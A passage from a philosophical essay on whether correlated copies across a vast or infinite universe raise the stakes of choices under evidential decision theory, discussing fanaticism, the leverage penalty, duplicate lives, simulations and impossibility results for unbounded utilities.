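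Adding more evil twins eventually raises the stakes again. With five, taking both boxes is better by $14,400 according to EDT, because it is evidence that all five will do less harm. MacAskill and colleagues infer that when an agent has many correlates, the stakes will almost always be higher on EDT, whichever act EDT favours, because the good and bad effects would nearly cancel only by a striking coincidence.

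That inference doesn't follow, because an evidential decision theorist goes by what she expects, and the expected effects can cancel without any coincidence in the world. If she thinks that good twins and evil twins are equally likely to be in the majority, and by the same margins, their expected contributions add up to zero. She needs some reason to think that agents who reason like her also tend to share her values. The inductive argument about anti-correlated agents helps here, because she knows of at least one agent with both her reasoning and her values, herself. Most creatures that evolved would also plausibly prefer happiness to suffering. But this is a claim about what distant agents want, and evidence about how they reason doesn't establish it.

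### Infinite worlds

EDT may give no verdict in an infinite universe, even though such a universe might seem to make the Wager irresistible. Infinitely many copies of the agent probably save ten people each if she takes only Box B, and one person each if she takes both boxes. In the standard arithmetic of infinite numbers, the two totals are equal.

To rank them, MacAskill and colleagues use a form of expansionism from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, which they call Expected Catching Up. It compares acts over a series of ever larger regions of space and time, all centred on the agent. One act is better than another if, beyond some size, every region contains more expected value given the first act than given the second. Under EDT, the principle favours taking only Box B, provided that correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones in every large enough region.

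An infinite universe also removes any lower limit on the credence in EDT that the Wager requires. CDT says that taking both boxes is better by one life however large the region is, while under EDT the advantage of taking only Box B grows without limit as the region includes more copies. At a credence of one in a trillion in EDT, about 114 billion exact copies are enough to favor taking only Box B. In an infinite universe, every sufficiently large region contains that many, and any credence above zero would be enough. The exact exchange rate between the theories also doesn't matter, as long as it is finite.

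However, Expected Catching Up conflicts with the Pareto principle. Under this principle, if two worlds contain exactly the same people and nobody is worse off in the first, the first is at least as good as the second. If somebody is also better off in the first, it is better. Moving people around without changing anyone's welfare therefore can't make a world better or worse.

Suppose that correlated agents are twice as common as anti-correlated agents in every large region, but that there are infinitely many of both. Because both groups are infinite, we can rearrange the people they save so that those saved by anti-correlated agents are twice as common instead. Nobody's welfare has changed, so Pareto implies that each rearranged world is exactly as good as the original. But Expected Catching Up now favours taking both boxes, so its verdict depends on where people are, which seems morally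 irrelevant.

Giving up the principle also has a drawback. MacAskill and colleagues cite a proof by Amanda Askell that Pareto, together with other very plausible assumptions, makes many pairs of infinite worlds incomparable. They therefore restrict their conclusion to people who want to avoid widespread incomparability. For someone who keeps Pareto, the Wager may fail. Taking both boxes causes one more person to survive and harms nobody, so Pareto is enough to support the causal verdict. But the evidential comparison involves infinitely many gains and losses and may have no answer.

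### Fanaticism about decision theories

In the infinite version of the Wager, a tiny credence in a theory with enormous stakes outweighs near certainty in its rival. This closely resembles fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous good outweighs a sure thing. Baker examines the same problem for people who hedge between moral theories. Suppose someone is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory, on which her two options are worth 10 and 5, and gives the remaining 0.001% to a fanatical theory, on which they are worth 5 and 1,000,000. The options' expected values are about 10 and 15, so she must follow the theory she is almost certain is false.

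A limit on stakes would prevent this. Baker considers passing each theory's values through a function that levels off at 100, which makes the moderate option win by about 10 to 5. If a similar limit in Moral Newcomb kept any advantage from counting for more than 100 lives, EDT would prevail over the one life at stake on CDT only for someone with more than about 1% credence in EDT, even if she had infinitely many copies. Someone with 5% credence in EDT could still accept the Wager.

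Baker points out that such a limit can make very different stakes count almost equally. If one theory puts 100,000 units at stake and another puts 10,000, both are near the limit, so an agent who is 51% confident in the second must follow it, although ten times as much is at stake on the first. The agent should also be uncertain whether a limit is appropriate. As the stakes grow, the case for the risky option barely changes if there is a limit but keeps getting stronger if there isn't, so an agent who hedges between the two possibilities is drawn back towards the fanatical verdict.

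Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, accepts this result. The essay compares three offers: 50,000 units of value if value is bounded, 10 billion units if it is unbounded, and a one-in-a-googol chance (one in 10¹⁰⁰) of infinite value if it is unbounded. To someone who thinks bounded and unbounded value are equally likely, the second offer seems better than the first. A fanatic prefers the third to the second, so the third also beats the first. A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objects that we have no basis for putting different theories of value on one numerical scale. This objection is weaker against the Wager, because EDT and CDT can share a single theory of value.

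Ignoring very small credences would have a more limited effect. A cut-off at one in a million would defeat the claim that any non-zero credence is enough, but it would hardly protect someone who finds EDT 1% likely. Baker argues that we can't claim to know that every high-stakes moral theory is false, and the same seems true of EDT, which has capable defenders. Cut-offs also have the odd consequence that a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a penny otherwise would count as a sure penny.

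A more drastic remedy is to rescale the theories so that each has influence in proportion to its credence alone. With two options, a 1% credence in EDT could then never outweigh a 99% credence in CDT. Baker's counterexample is an agent undecided between Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and Dudeism, a mock religion that mainly advises taking it easy. If she finds them equally credible, rescaling gives them equal weight, although far more seems to be at stake if Singer is right. Rescaling is also harder to justify for EDT and CDT, because they already have a common scale.

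So how fanatical the Wager is depends on the agent's credence in evidential theory. Acting on a 1% credence because several hundred times as much is at stake is the ordinary caution that leads people to buy insurance. But most opponents of fanaticism would reject acting on a one-in-a-trillion credence because the universe may be infinite.

### Doubts about the theories themselves

Some critics argue that there is nothing to hedge, because one of the two theories is plainly wrong. One objection is that the causal analysis of Newcomb's problem includes impossible outcomes, since nobody leaves with eleven doses or with none if the predictor never errs. This objection doesn't apply to a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Even with a perfect predictor, a causal decision theorist can reply that the table shows what each act would yield given what is already in the box, not what people are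 seen to receive. If the objection succeeded, it would be a reason to take only Box B without any wager.

A more troubling complaint is that EDT recommends paying for good news. One example is XOR Blackmail, which Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) credit to Soares and Fallenstein in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. A homeowner may have termites that would cost her $1,000,000. A reliable predictor who knows whether she has them sends her a letter asking for $1,000, and truthfully explains in it that she would receive the letter only if she has termites or will pay, but not both. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. People who would pay have them just as often as people who would refuse, and they lose $1,000 when they get the letter.

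The case is a problem for hedging as well as for EDT. Suppose the homeowner would otherwise give her money to charity and has 1% credence in EDT. The stakes are $999,000 on EDT and $1,000 on CDT, or $9,990 and $990 when weighted by her credences, so she should pay the blackmailer even if she has no correlates anywhere. One reply is that an evidential decision theorist would choose never to pay if she could choose a policy before any letter arrived. That suggests a revised theory, but it doesn't help someone who hedges with ordinary EDT.

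Isaacs and Levinstein think their own case, Torture, is more damaging because it involves no exotic predictor. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. A light then flashes in each of two rounds, and they erase his memory in between. Each flash is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time. If he doesn't pay, seeing red leaves him 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, he is less confident, because he may be looking at a light he has already rigged. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, even though paying only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this result depends on a disputed view of how people should update their beliefs when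 they don't know what time it is.

Other critics attack the argument that evidential decision theorists end up richer. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) observes that for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some cases, and he constructs a sequence of choices in which evidential decision theorists predictably do worse. Schwarz discusses a simpler case in which a predictor tells a gambler whether she will win her next bet on a baseball game. Suppose the Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times in ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Whether the gambler is told she will win or lose, the Red Sox bet looks better by $1, so an evidential decision theorist always makes it and loses an average of 70 cents. A causal decision theorist bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. Arif Ahmed, who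 defends evidential decision theory, replies that what the gambler can foresee depends on her evidence. Once she knows she will win, she can foresee that she will win more by betting on the Red Sox.

These are reasons to lower one's credence in EDT, but they defeat the Wager only if they lower it below the levels in the table, which is hard to justify while specialists still disagree. Even someone with no credence in EDT would have to consider FDT, because MacAskill and colleagues intend the Wager to cover any theory that counts non-causal links between agents. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay in both XOR Blackmail and Torture, since her decision procedure affects neither the termites nor the coin, but she still takes her copies' choices into account.

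*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) raises the objection that bears most directly on copies. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. The paper constructs one against an evidential decision theorist with memory loss, and shows that it also works against two copies with perfect memories who bet from a joint account without communicating. It suggests that the agent might escape by applying EDT only when her choice is evidence about something other than similar decisions, though it is unclear whether she can do so coherently. If she did, she could still take one box in Newcomb's problem when her choice was evidence only about the box's contents, but her copies' choices would no longer raise the stakes.

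## Do limits on counting people remove the added stakes?

An agent could accept EDT and still object to adding up lives across so many correlated agents. Most such objections were first made in response to Pascal's mugger, who offers one person influence over a vast number of others. They work less well when a vast number of people each have a little influence.

### The leverage penalty

Hanson's leverage penalty rests on a counting argument, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, sets out. Suppose a finite world contains *X* people, and a fraction *f* of them each decide the fate of *N* others. There are then *f* × *X* × *N* cases of one person deciding another's fate. But only a few people can decide any given person's fate. If the limit is *k*, there are at most *k* × *X* such cases, so

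*f* ≤ *k*/*N*.

Yudkowsky allows each person ten fateful occasions with ten deciders on each, which makes *k* equal to 100. An agent who doesn't yet know who she is should treat herself as a random member of the population, and so give herself at most a 100/*N* chance of having such influence.

This means the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. If he promises to save *N* people, she should expect to save at most *N* × 100/*N*, or 100 people, before she discounts for the oddity of his story. The *N* cancels, so she has no more reason to pay for 3↑↑↑↑3 lives than for a million. Yudkowsky thinks she must also penalise complicated hypotheses. Otherwise, adding up one expected life for every number the mugger might name would still give an infinite sum.

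Evidence can still change what she does. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, and she thinks this is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. The expected number of lives saved by paying him rises a billionfold, so she pays, though she is still almost certain he is lying. Yudkowsky thinks her behaviour is sensible, but he finds her state of mind suspicious.

He worries more about what the penalty would stop her from believing. He imagines a physicist who discovers simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy and imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people (1 followed by a googol of zeros). People alive today would then influence a googolplex of lives, and no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. The physicist's colleague would therefore have to reject the equations, whatever the telescopes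 showed.

With smaller numbers, the penalty is easy to overcome. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the 10¹¹ or so humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of them is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which anyone can get by looking around the room, since hardly anyone but an early human would see what they see. The penalty therefore doesn't always prevent people from concluding that they have unusual influence.

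It also has no effect on correlated choice. The table compares two ways in which 10³⁰ lives could depend on people's decisions, taking *k* as 1 for simplicity.

| | One pivotal agent | Correlated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents deciding | 1 | 10³⁰ |
| People each agent can save | 10³⁰ | 1 |
| Highest prior the penalty allows for being such an agent | 10⁻³⁰ | 1 |
| Lives saved if every such agent helps | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ |

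None of the donors has unusual influence, so none has to overcome a low prior. Yet if a donor's choice has a correlation *c* of 0.01 with each of the others' choices, her decision to help is evidence that about 10²⁸ more people will live.

The counting argument doesn't support extending the penalty to this case, though a defender might reply that this is also influence over 10²⁸ people and so equally improbable. The argument assumes that only a few people can decide any one person's fate. If all the donors' choices are evidence about one another, every rescued person's fate is linked to all 10³⁰ donors. Then *k* equals *N*, so *k*/*N* is 1 and sets no limit.

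Paul Christiano made the same basic point in a discussion of his essay *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. The essay is about agents for whom there is always another outcome more than twice as good as the last. Suppose such an agent holds a lottery in which each better prize is half as likely as the one before. She would gladly swap any prize for an even chance of the next prize or nothing. If she swaps every prize, she gets back the lottery she started with, so she must think it better than itself. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, suggested that a leverage penalty might rule out such lotteries by making the largest prizes extremely improbable.

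Christiano replied that if one decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there could just as well be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations making correlated decisions about what to eat. In that case, he wrote, "the stakes of everything are similarly mathematically big". Soares agreed. To remove these stakes, a penalty would have to make enormous universes improbable in proportion to their size, which Christiano finds incredible. A universe of 3↑↑↑3 people seems to him perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than ours, far short of the factor of 3↑↑↑3 that such a penalty would require. He had never heard anyone seriously argue that we should be perfectly confident the world isn't giant.

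Soares did not defend dividing by the number of people. He suspected the mistake was assigning probabilities and utilities to whole universes, which he found much less secure than assigning them to questions such as whether the shop has milk. He also argued that regions we cannot reach should not affect our decisions, except perhaps where the inhabitants are thinking about us in particular. A causal decision theorist can easily accept this. An evidential decision theorist can't if she thinks her choice is evidence about what happens in those regions, and a functional decision theorist would have to widen the exception to include every place where her decision procedure is running.

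One version of the penalty would remove the added stakes. Yudkowsky wonders what reality would have to be like for the penalty to be true, and suggests that each universe might have a fixed amount of "reality" to share among everything in it. In a universe of *N* people, each person would then have a 1/*N* share. If *N* donors saved one person each, they would together achieve *N* × 1/*N*, the equivalent of one life in a universe with a single inhabitant. Yudkowsky calls this "magical reality fluid" to mark his own confusion about it. This version makes a person count for less because other people exist elsewhere, and no longer concerns who has unusual influence. Valuing bigger universes less than in proportion to their size would have much the same effect.

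### Counting each life only once

Another way to limit the stakes is to count exact duplicates only once. If two people have exactly the same experiences from birth to death, perhaps saving both is no better than saving one. In Garriga and Vilenkin's picture, even an infinite universe contains only finitely many different lives of any given size, so counting each different life once would make an infinite total finite.

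Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues against Unification, the claim that two brains in identical states share a single experience. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing someone might be harmless because the resulting brain state already existed in another galaxy. Someone's brain could also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state found nowhere else in space or time, and stop two minutes later. Bostrom could find only one published defender of Unification, the philosopher Zuboff. Pruss, in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, supports Bostrom's view by describing a very strong intuition that duplicating a mind and its surroundings far away exactly doubles the number of minds.

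Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. Cosmologists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, some observers will read 3.1 degrees by accident even if the true figure is 2.7. We can normally set them aside because they are rare. But under Unification, each possible experience occurs only once, however many brains have it. There would then be about as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, and we could no longer use a reading to judge which temperature is more likely.

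Bostrom's argument implies that copies in different galaxies are separate minds, even if their choices always match. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, and splits each of its wires lengthwise with a layer of insulation. He thinks a second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because each half of the computer would from then on respond separately if it received a different input. Copies in different galaxies would also respond separately to different inputs. Their choices match because they are alike, even though nothing connects them.

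These arguments are mostly about how many experiences exist. Someone could accept that two experiences exist and still care less about the second. Soares reports conflicting intuitions about whether an extra copy of the same happy people is almost worthless or doubles the good. Christiano is not drawn to counting only distinct experiences, and thinks every precise version of the idea he knows of has crazy consequences.

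If only distinct lives count, a million exact copies of a donor who save a million exact duplicates of one person achieve no more than one donor who saves one person. But near copies usually save different people, and those lives still add up. Even exact copies may save different people, because a donor knows almost nothing about the stranger her gift will help, so her copies can have identical thoughts and still help different strangers.

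The total is then limited, but the limit is very high. Yudkowsky estimates that a brain receives about a megabit of sensory information per second after early processing. At that rate, a century of input could take roughly 10 to the power of 10¹⁵ different forms. Many of those lives would feel the same, but the Wager requires far fewer. Even with a one-in-a-trillion credence in EDT, it requires only about 114 billion exact copies.

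The effect of refusing to count duplicates depends on the size of the universe. Let *D* be the number of possible distinct lives and *M* the number of lives people actually live. If every possible life were equally likely, the chance that a rescued person's life had no duplicate elsewhere would be about *e*^(−*M*/*D*).

| Lives lived, compared with possible distinct lives | Chance that a rescued life is not a duplicate |
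|---|---|
| One thousandth as many | 99.9% |
| Equally many | 37% |
| Ten times as many | 0.005% |

If duplicate lives don't count, nearly all the added stakes remain in a universe much smaller than *D*, because duplicates are rare there. In a much larger universe, almost every possible life happens somewhere whatever anyone does, so the donor's copies add almost nothing by saving people, and she adds almost nothing by saving her neighbour. Bostrom makes this objection about an infinite universe, in which Unification implies that we can't cause any pleasure or pain. Refusing to count duplicates therefore removes the stakes of correlated choice only in a universe where it also removes the ordinary reason to help anyone.

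### Agents who wrongly believe they are pivotal

A more promising limit depends on correlation. Christiano observes that a universe big enough for one decision to affect 3↑↑↑3 people will plausibly contain about 3↑↑↑3 people who wrongly believe they face such a decision. If they all reason alike, a policy of acting on that belief leaves each of them worse off, and their combined loss may be as large as what is at stake in the one real case.

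Suppose a mugger's offer is genuine for one agent, who can save 10³⁰ lives by paying. Another 10³³ agents have exactly the same evidence, but their muggers are lying. Each agent's money would otherwise go to a charity that saves one person for every hundred such gifts. All the agents choose alike. If they pay, they save 10³⁰ people but forgo saving 10³¹, so they should refuse.

The result depends on how many agents are mistaken. The last column shows the highest cost per agent at which paying is still worthwhile, calculated as the number of lives at stake divided by the number of mistaken agents.

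| Mistaken agents | Lives lost if all pay | Net effect of paying | Break-even cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about +10³⁰ | 1,000 lives |
| 10³⁰ | 10²⁸ | +9.9 × 10²⁹ | 1 life |
| 10³² | 10³⁰ | 0 | 0.01 lives |
| 10³³ | 10³¹ | −9 × 10³⁰ | 0.001 lives |
| 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ | about −10³⁴ | 0.000001 lives |

An agent who considers only her own payment can reach the same answer if she knows these numbers. With 10³³ mistaken agents, she has about one chance in 10³³ of saving 10³⁰ people. That chance is worth a thousandth of a life, and her payment costs ten times as much.

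Correlation matters when she doesn't know whether the mistaken agents exist. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that there are 10³³ of them and that there are none. If she considers only herself, she has about a 50% chance of being the real case, and 5 × 10²⁹ expected lives seem well worth the money. (She would not reach this conclusion if she already thought herself likelier to be in a world with more agents like her.) If she considers everyone who chooses as she does, paying saves 10³⁰ people whether or not the mistaken agents exist, but its expected cost is equivalent to 5 × 10³⁰ lives, so she refuses. She would refuse at any probability above 10% that the mistaken agents exist.

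This reasoning works only if the number of mistaken agents grows with the stakes. That is plausible if the mugger promises to save people, because in a universe with more people, more of them could be deluded or defrauded. It is much less plausible if he threatens to make a single person suffer 3↑↑↑3 times as intensely, or to create 3↑↑↑3 suffering pigs, since neither would add deceived agents. Christiano admits that the required link between value and agency isn't obvious.

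The mistaken agents must also have the same evidence as the real one. If she can see something that they can't, she can act on it without committing them to the same choice. Yudkowsky warns against assuming too readily that she has no such evidence. Someone who always assumes she is deluded will treat each new piece of evidence as another delusion, so she could never discover that she was in an important position.

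The losses also have to be real. A person who gives away money in a dream still has it when she wakes. If only one in a thousand of the 10³³ mistaken agents loses anything by paying, the total loss falls to 10²⁸ lives and they should all pay. This matters because many of the mistaken agents used as examples in this debate are dreaming or hallucinating.

Even if all these conditions hold, the argument applies only to agents who are wrong about their position. It gives no reason to reject a long shot when donors know the true odds, as they do with Charity T, which has one chance in a trillion of saving ten trillion people. If 10¹⁵ donors choose it and their chances are independent, about a thousand gifts succeed and save 10¹⁶ people in total, ten times as many as Charity A would have saved.

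### Muggers who might reward refusal

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) offers a reply that sounds similar but works differently. It continues Bostrom's dialogue with a stranger who asks Pascal to imagine another visitor, one who would give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the mugger down. This is absurdly unlikely, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger draws Pascal's attention to the unlikely rewards for paying, and Pascal overlooks the equally unlikely rewards for refusing, which cancel them out.

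Hiller and Hasan do not recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. Driving a car has a tiny chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel. Pascal also can't split the danger that the mugger will knock him out across quadrillions of possible instants and then dismiss it as minute at each one, because stepping back reduces the danger at every instant.

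Yudkowsky had already argued that remote possibilities would never balance exactly. Suppose paying has one chance in ten billion of saving 10³⁰ people, and refusing has almost the same chance. Unless the two probabilities agree to within about one part in 10²⁰, the choices differ by more than one expected life saved. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of remote possibilities than from the other, but concede that if he did, perhaps he should pay. Their answer is reasonable if Pascal knows nothing about the mugger's world, but it would fail as soon as he learned anything relevant.

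The donor's position lacks this symmetry, because she has some reason to expect that similar agents will help if she does, and no equally good reason to expect the opposite. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, an essay about cooperating with distant agents, adds that even slight evidence in favour of an act is multiplied across every copy, so an expected total near zero would be suspicious. The argument from mistaken agents doesn't need the total to be near zero. In the example, refusing is better because the costs of paying are ten times the benefits, and it would still be better if either estimate were off by a factor of two.

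### Simulated copies and the far future

*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) applies the idea of mistaken agents to a dispute among altruists. Some think the far future could contain so many lives that helping anyone alive today is negligible by comparison. Tomasik points out that advanced civilisations might run many short simulations of planets like ours. The people in them would also think the far future depended on them, but most of their worlds would end within decades or centuries.

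He asks what happens if an altruist and all her simulated copies make the same choice. Suppose there are *R* simulated Earths for each real one. Let *E* be the amount of experience on one Earth in the near term, and *N* the amount in the far future of a real Earth. Helping people now works on every Earth, so it is worth (1 + *R*) × *E*. Trying to improve the far future works only on the real one. It is worth *N* × *T* × *D*, where *T* is how much more valuable it is to influence a unit of future experience, and *D* is a discount for the difficulty of doing so. If short simulations of planets at our stage make up a fraction *F* of all far-future experience, then *R* is *F* × *N*/*E*. Dividing one value by the other gives

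far-future value ÷ near-term value = *T* × *D* ÷ (*E*/*N* + *F*).

Tomasik suggests 10⁴ for *T*, because future minds might have far more intense experiences, and 10⁻³ for *D*. He thinks *E*/*N* is perhaps 10⁻³⁰ or less. With no simulations, *F* is zero and working for the far future is at least 10³¹ times better than working for the near term. If *F* is one in a million, there are at least 10²⁴ simulated Earths for each real one, and the advantage falls to about 10⁷. Simulations therefore remove most of the advantage without reversing it. With these values of *T* and *D*, the far future would remain about ten times more important even if *F* were 1. The near term could matter more only if *T* × *D* were smaller than *F*, which is possible, since all three numbers are guesses.

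The argument doesn't require much confidence that simulations exist. Riley Harris's *Summary: Simulation expectation* notes that the usual case for thinking we are simulated is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber everyone else. Tomasik needs much less confidence, because he counts all the copies that might exist. If an altruist assigns a 1% probability to *F* being one in a million, and otherwise expects no simulations, she should expect 10²² simulated copies for each real Earth. The far future's advantage is then about 10⁹, much closer to 10⁷ than to 10³¹.

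Tomasik's argument moderates fanaticism by raising the stakes of ordinary help. If duplicates don't count, and the simulated Earths are exact duplicates of the real one, then helping people on them adds nothing, and the far future regains its full advantage over ordinary help. Someone who accepted both Tomasik's argument and this limit on counting could therefore end up more fanatical than someone who accepted only his argument.

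None of these limits gives the donor a reason to treat her choice between Charity A and Charity B as small, unless she also accepts that people count for less in a larger universe. Only the narrower argument from mistaken agents still works. It can give an agent reason to reject a long shot that depends on her being in an extraordinary position, provided that enough others share her evidence and would really lose something by acting on it.

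## Not knowing how many copies there are

The examples so far have fixed the number of correlated donors at a million or at 10³⁰. A real donor doesn't know the number, which could be anything from zero to infinity. Under EDT, her stakes grow with the number, so the hypothesis that it is vast can dominate her decision even if she thinks it almost certainly false. A donor who would never give to Charity T may therefore still face a long-shot bet on the size of the universe.

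### A small universe and a huge one

If *n* other donors each have the same correlation *c* with her, the difference between her options is *d* × (1 + *c* × *n*). A risk-neutral donor who is unsure of *n* uses its expected value. A larger factor alone doesn't change which option she prefers, so uncertainty about *n* affects her choice only when one option is better in a small universe and another in a large one.

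Suppose the donor can save ten people by exploiting a quirk of her town's water supply, or two by following an argument that would occur to any careful donor. Nobody else faces a similar quirk, and she thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the universe is huge.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Lives saved by using the quirk | Expected lives saved by following the general argument |
|---|---|---|---|
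| Small universe, no correlated donors | nearly 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Huge universe, 10³⁰ donors with a *c* of 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 10 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Both together | | 10 | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |

An evidential decision theorist follows the general argument, even though she is 99.9999999999% confident that this saves eight fewer people. She would do the same at any probability of a huge universe above about 4 × 10⁻²⁸. A causal decision theorist uses the quirk. The leverage penalty doesn't help, because the donor would have no unusual influence in the huge universe.

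### Betting on the larger universe

Philosophers have mostly discussed the size of the universe as a question about belief. In Nick Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher case, physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. On one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and on the other, a trillion trillion trillion. Just before the physicists run an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother. He reasons as if he were a random pick from all the observers who might exist, a rule called the self-indication assumption. Far more of those observers live in the larger universe, so he is almost certain that it is the real one.

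In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) asks how the philosopher should bet and leaves aside what he should believe. Under this theory, an agent treats her decision as linked to other agents' decisions whenever the link would hold if they all believed in it. She then maximises expected utility given the link, using the probabilities someone outside both universes would assign. Armstrong presents this as a version of FDT for people unsure of their place in the world.

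Suppose there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and 10²⁴ of them in the larger. Each can pay £*x* for a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is the larger one. An outsider thinks the two universes equally likely, and the philosophers all decide alike. An altruist who adds up everybody's winnings expects a total of

½ × 10²⁴ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*,

which is positive unless *x* is within about 10⁻²⁴ of £1. He therefore accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one. A selfish philosopher counts only his own winnings, so he expects ½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* and pays at most 50p.

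The result for selfish agents depends on what selfishness means. If a philosopher cares only about one particular body, and a world without that body is worth nothing to him, he bets like the altruist, because the body is much more likely to exist in the larger universe.

Armstrong's account explains the altruist's bet without requiring him to be nearly certain of anything. He accepts such long odds because 10²⁴ people win together if he is right. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a billion to one, the possible winnings, weighted by probability, would still be about 10¹⁵ times the possible losses, so he would keep betting on the larger universe. This makes him fanatical, though no longer presumptuous about physics. Armstrong concedes that the result may be as counter-intuitive as other cases in which tiny probabilities of large utilities determine the choice.

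An agent also has to avoid counting the extra philosophers twice. If the altruist used the self-indication assumption to make the larger universe 10²⁴ times more probable, and then multiplied his winnings by 10²⁴, he would accept odds of 10⁴⁸ to one. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist who keeps the outsider's probabilities generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who uses the self-indication assumption. So rejecting evidential decision theory doesn't by itself prevent someone from betting heavily on a larger universe.

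### When the expected number is infinite

With only two hypotheses, the expected number of donors is at least finite. But a real donor can always think of a larger universe. Suppose each universe is half as probable as the one before and contains ten times as many donors. Each then adds five times as much to the expected number as the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

The St Petersburg game has the same structure. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the expectation is infinite even though every prize is finite.

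In the discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano argues that our credences about the world's population already look like this. He thinks there is at least a 5% chance that a civilisation could last extraordinarily long by computing with almost no loss of energy, which would multiply the number of happy lives by far more than 10¹⁰⁰. He suggests a 20% chance that the universe extends vastly beyond the part we can reach, and a 5% chance that it includes every possible set of physical constants. Several of these could be true together. Someone who accepts 10¹⁰⁰ more people has little reason to find 10¹⁰⁰⁰ more far less likely.

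These percentages are guesses, but the conclusion requires only that the probabilities fall more slowly than the populations rise. Anyone who judges hypotheses by their simplicity will find this hard to deny, as in Pascal's mugging.

### What the impossibility results prove

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* shows that the problem with infinite expectations lies in an agent's preferences, not just in the arithmetic. Its proofs don't assume that the agent has a utility function.

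The first result uses the lottery that an agent must think better than itself to show that three assumptions are inconsistent. The first is that the agent never prefers each of two lotteries to the other. The second is that there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. The third is that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, even if it has infinitely many parts.

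Suppose the lottery gives her nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. If she swaps every result for an even chance of the next prize or nothing, her chance of getting nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is still 1/2. Her chance of the first prize is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the other chances are also unchanged. She therefore ends up with the same lottery even though every swap was an improvement.

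The second result uses a weaker assumption about improving lotteries, but it requires that outcomes can get worse without limit as well as better. An example would be a policy that saves lives in some universes and causes deaths in others, with no limit on the number in either case.

| Probability | Lives saved (+) or lost (−) | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 1/4 | −3 | −0.75 |
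| 1/8 | +9 | +1.125 |
| 1/16 | −27 | −1.6875 |
| 1/32 | +81 | about +2.53 |
| … | … | … |

If we pair the first row with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has a negative total, so the policy is a mixture of gambles that are each worse than doing nothing. If we instead leave the first row by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part has a positive total, so the policy is a mixture of gambles that are each better than doing nothing. An agent who thinks that a mixture of bad gambles is bad and a mixture of good gambles is good must judge the same policy both worse and better than doing nothing.

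*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how such preferences could cost someone money. Lin values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game, which is worth more to her than any finite sum. A stranger offers her $100 and a ticket for another such game in exchange for hers, so she spends $50 on a ride to make the swap. On the doorstep, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. She would rather keep her own ticket than have $116, so she goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she was bound to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

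Soares objects that the proofs assume preferences over every lottery, including those that mix infinitely many prospects. He thinks an agent's preferences could cover a narrower range. Another commenter, Scott Garrabrant, explains that this range could still include lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, provided that extreme outcomes are unlikely enough to keep the expected utility finite. For example, if the probability of a universe falls by a factor of 20 whenever its population rises by a factor of ten, each hypothesis adds half as much as the one before, and the sum is finite. Neither mixing finitely many such lotteries nor learning something new ever produces an infinite expectation.

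This reply avoids the contradiction only for someone whose beliefs meet the condition. Another commenter argues that, under the standard formal version of Occam's razor, no unbounded utility function that a computer could calculate meets it. Christiano answers that if his own credences look like a St Petersburg lottery, a theory that excludes such lotteries excludes the situation he is in. Soares doubts that his own credences look like that, partly because he leaves out regions that nobody here can affect, which an evidential decision theorist can't do.

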